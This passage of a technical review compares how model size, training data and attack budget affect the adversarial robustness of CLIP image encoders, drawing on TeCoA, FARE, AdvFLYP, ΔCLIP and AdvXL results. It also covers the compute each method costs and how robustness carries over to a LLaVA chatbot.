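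| Method | Clean, B/32 | Clean, L | Robust, B/32 | Robust, L | Survivors, B/32 | Survivors, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 66.4% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 71% | 58% |
| PMG-FT | 57.4% | 67.1% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 66% | 58% |
| FARE | 59.7% | 67.7% | 37.2% | 39.6% | 62% | 59% |
| AoS | 61.7% | 68.4% | 42.2% | 43.5% | 68% | 64% |
| Dong and colleagues | 62.1% | 68.4% | 42.7% | 44.3% | 69% | 65% |

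Clean accuracy rises by 6 to 14 points from B/32 to L, but robust accuracy rises by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. With every method, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack is lower for the larger encoder. Some of that drop probably comes from harder images that only the larger encoder gets right. Choosing a better method for the B/32 raises robust accuracy by 5 points, at least twice the gain from switching to the larger encoder under any one method.

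Dong and colleagues also report results under 20-step PGD, which make the larger encoder look more robust than it is. With TeCoA, the larger encoder gains 4.0 points under PGD but only 0.8 under AutoAttack.

### More fine-tuning data at one size

Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on image-caption pairs from LAION-400M with CLIP's original contrastive loss, attacking all images in a batch together. The full version also penalises changes in the image vectors and predictions. With the encoder kept at B/32, increasing the training set from 100,000 to one million pairs raised average accuracy over 14 datasets from 31.8% to 37.7% under AutoAttack at 1/255, and from 53.7% to 55.8% on clean images.

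Training on ten times as much data therefore added 6 points, while more than tripling the encoder's parameters added at most 2.4 points in Dong and colleagues' results. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different methods and datasets. Xing and colleagues also trained until a validation score stopped improving, so the model with more data may have trained for more steps.

The kind of training data also matters. Without the two penalties, AdvFLYP scored 34.9% when trained on a million image-caption pairs from the web, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images. Training with the contrastive loss on ImageNet, using class names as captions, gave 31.2%. AdvFLYP's advantage over TeCoA therefore seems to come from the web images and their varied captions, since the loss alone gave no improvement.

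A lead on ImageNet may not carry over to other images of the same classes. Under attack at 1/255, an encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet with PMG-FT's method scored 39.4% on ImageNet, compared with 31.2% for full AdvFLYP. But AdvFLYP scored slightly higher on each of four other test sets with the same classes, including sketches and oddly placed objects.

Comparisons between papers are no more reliable after adversarial training than before it. Xing and colleagues report 21.4% accuracy for a FARE-tuned B/32 on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 1/255, while Dong and colleagues report 65.0%. This gap between two implementations of the same method is much larger than any effect of size described above.

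### Pretraining on attacked images

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues trained an encoder on attacked images from the start. ΔCLIP learns by the usual contrastive loss, except that PGD first changes the images to make the right captions look wrong. Training ran in three stages on DataComp-1B:

1. 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels, with two PGD steps at 4/255.
2. 512 million samples at 224 pixels, with three steps at 4/255.
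3. 128 million samples at 336 pixels, with four steps at 8/255.

The resulting H/14 classifies 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under attack at 4/255, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. The table compares it with fine-tuned L/14 encoders under the same two APGD attacks. Brackets give the budget used in fine-tuning, and the last two columns are averages over nine datasets outside the ImageNet family.

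| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine others, clean | Nine others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14-336, undefended | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA L/14 (2/255) | 80.1% | 35.7% | 54.8% | 19.8% |
| FARE L/14 (2/255) | 74.5% | 17.4% | 64.1% | 13.2% |
| TeCoA L/14 (4/255) | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE L/14 (4/255) | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP H/14-336 | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

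Under attack on ImageNet, ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more accurate than the stronger TeCoA encoder. Clean accuracy can't explain the gap, because it is almost the same for both. ΔCLIP's lead is even larger on the other datasets. On Stanford Cars, it keeps 88.0%, while the best fine-tuned encoder keeps 12.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet overfit to it, which fits Xing and colleagues' finding that training on image-text pairs from the web transfers better.

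It would be wrong to credit the lead to size, because nearly everything else differs too.

| | TeCoA and FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image-encoder parameters | 0.30B | 0.63B |
| Starting point | OpenAI's finished encoder | new image encoder, with a text network already trained on clean data |
| Source of attacked images | ImageNet, 1.28M images | DataComp-1B, over a billion pairs |
| Attacked samples seen | about 2.6M | 5.76B |
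| Text | class names for TeCoA, none for FARE | web captions and machine-written ones in equal parts |
| Loss | classification, or distance to the original vector | contrastive, plus a loss for writing captions |
| Final resolution | 224 px | 336 px |
| Training budget | 2/255 or 4/255 | 4/255, then 8/255 |

The attack budget used in training can have a large effect on its own. Raising FARE's budget from 2/255 to 4/255 roughly doubled the L/14's ImageNet accuracy under 4/255 attacks, from 17.4% to 35.4%, with no change in model size or data. ΔCLIP finished training at 8/255, which probably accounts for some of its lead. Wang and colleagues say the captioning loss helped robustness in early experiments.

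The protection extends to chatbots built on the encoder. With images attacked at 4/255, LLaVA answered 0.3% of questions about photographs correctly using OpenAI's L/14, 30.5% using a FARE encoder and 59.6% using ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues then trained the chatbot itself on attacked images, which raised its score at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%. The same training caused a chatbot with an ordinary CLIP encoder to collapse. This suggests that hardening the encoder first makes later adversarial training workable.

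### Size and data varied separately

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, comes closer to separating the causes. Wang, Li and colleagues trained ViTs on attacked images under the name AdvXL. For web data they used a contrastive loss with a frozen CLIP-style text network, much as ΔCLIP does. They also trained on ImageNet's labelled images, so the ImageNet results below are not zero-shot.

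Every encoder was trained first on small images for a long stage, then on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels. The sample counts in the table are for the first stage. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations, and robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Encoder | Training images | Samples | Compute | Clean | Robust | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | ImageNet | 256M | 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.0% | 72% |
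| L/16 | ImageNet | 256M | 1.7 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 73% |
| H/14 | ImageNet | 256M | 5.7 | 76.7% | 54.8% | 71% |
| L/16 | with ImageNet-21k | 256M | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% | 74% |
| L/16 | with ImageNet-21k | 789M | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 76% |
| H/14 | with ImageNet-21k | 789M | 6.3 | 79.0% | 60.5% | 77% |
| L/16 | with LAION-400M | 2.56B | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 77% |
| H/14 | with DataComp-1B | 5.12B | 26.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% | 82% |

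In the first three rows, the encoder changes and the data stays fixed. Going from B/16 to L/16 gains 2.0 points, and going on to H/14 loses 0.2, although the H/14 used more than three times as much compute as the L/16. On ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images, the H/14 beats the L/16 by 2.2 points. The AdvXL paper concludes that larger models need correspondingly larger training sets.

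Two other pairs of rows keep the model fixed at L/16. Adding ImageNet-21k with the same number of samples and compute gains 1.1 points, and tripling the samples from that larger dataset gains another 2.2. But Wang and colleagues found diminishing gains when they trained the L/16 for longer on ImageNet alone, so extra training seems worthwhile only with new images.

In the web-scale rows, both the data and the training length change. The L/16 trained with LAION-400M scores 7.2 points higher than its ImageNet-only version, and the H/14 trained with DataComp-1B scores 13.4 points higher. The share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack also rises, from 71% to 82% for the H/14, but hardly changes across the three model sizes trained on ImageNet.

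The largest comparison of model sizes used encoders trained on DataComp-1B and tested with AutoAttack. After a short additional training stage at 336 pixels, H/14 and g/14 both had 83.9% clean accuracy, and their robust accuracy at 4/255 was 69.8% and 71.0%, respectively. Both were trained on the same data for the same number of samples, so they differ mainly in size. The larger g/14 took 1.6 times the compute, and its robust accuracy was 1.2 points higher. With 5,000 test images, sampling error could account for much of that gap, though g/14 was also slightly ahead under two other types of attack.

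AdvXL's 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet was 11.4 points above the previous record. Neither ΔCLIP nor the fine-tuned encoders from 2026 have surpassed it, but ΔCLIP relies less on ImageNet's labels. ΔCLIP scores lower than AdvXL mostly because its clean accuracy is lower. Under attack, ΔCLIP still correctly classifies 80% of the images it initially got right, compared with 83% for AdvXL's H/14.

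### Two readings of the results

Scale may improve robustness once training rewards it, or the improvement may come mostly from training on attacked images, with scale adding little. Comparing ΔCLIP with the fine-tuned L/14s can't show which explanation is right, because ΔCLIP would have a large lead in either case.

The AdvXL comparisons at fixed data support the second reading. Using a larger encoder changed results by −0.2 to 2.2 points, while more data and longer training added 7 to 13 points at a fixed encoder size. Similarly, in the fine-tuning results from Dong and colleagues, a larger encoder added at most 2.4 points. The importance of data is also consistent with the Gaussian data model, in which robustness requires many more examples than accuracy does.

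Training data matters as well as compute on attacked images. An L/16 trained partly on ImageNet-21k beat an H/14 trained on ImageNet alone, 56.1% to 54.8%, with less than a third of the compute. Increasing model size may also help more as data grows. The gain from L/16 to H/14 on ImageNet-21k suggests this, but the smaller gain from H/14 to g/14 on DataComp-1B does not.

AdvXL measured all of this on classes whose labels were in the encoders' training data. To test it zero-shot, researchers could use ΔCLIP's recipe to train encoders of sizes L, H and g on the same samples, then repeat the training at one size with fewer distinct image-text pairs but the same total number of samples.

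### Compute and clean accuracy

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the encoder, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training at the same resolution. AdvXL made this practical by reducing compute in two ways, which Wang and colleagues tested on a B/16. Shrinking images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut that stage's compute by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one PGD step or three, provided that a short final stage used full-size images and three steps. Without that final stage, it was 39.3%.

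ΔCLIP uses the same approach, and Wang and colleagues report that training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. By a rough count of image patches times passes, this took about 500 times as much compute as fine-tuning an L/14 with FARE. But it took only about a quarter of the compute needed for ordinary training of an H/14 on 32 billion samples at 224 pixels, leaving aside the text networks. Most of ΔCLIP's samples are small images with 64 patches each instead of 256, which saves more compute than the attacks add.

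Wang and colleagues say that ΔCLIP loses little or no clean accuracy, but they compare it mainly with OpenAI's encoder from 2021. An ordinary L/14 trained on DataComp-1B has half of ΔCLIP's parameters and reaches 79.2% on ImageNet, 4.4 points more than ΔCLIP. Longer training may explain part of that gap, since the ordinary encoder saw 12.8 billion samples and ΔCLIP saw fewer than 6 billion. On satellite images, ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is 37.8%, compared with 62.6% for OpenAI's L/14. Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP's accuracy on these images falls to 5.0%, below the 11.1% of a FARE-tuned L/14.
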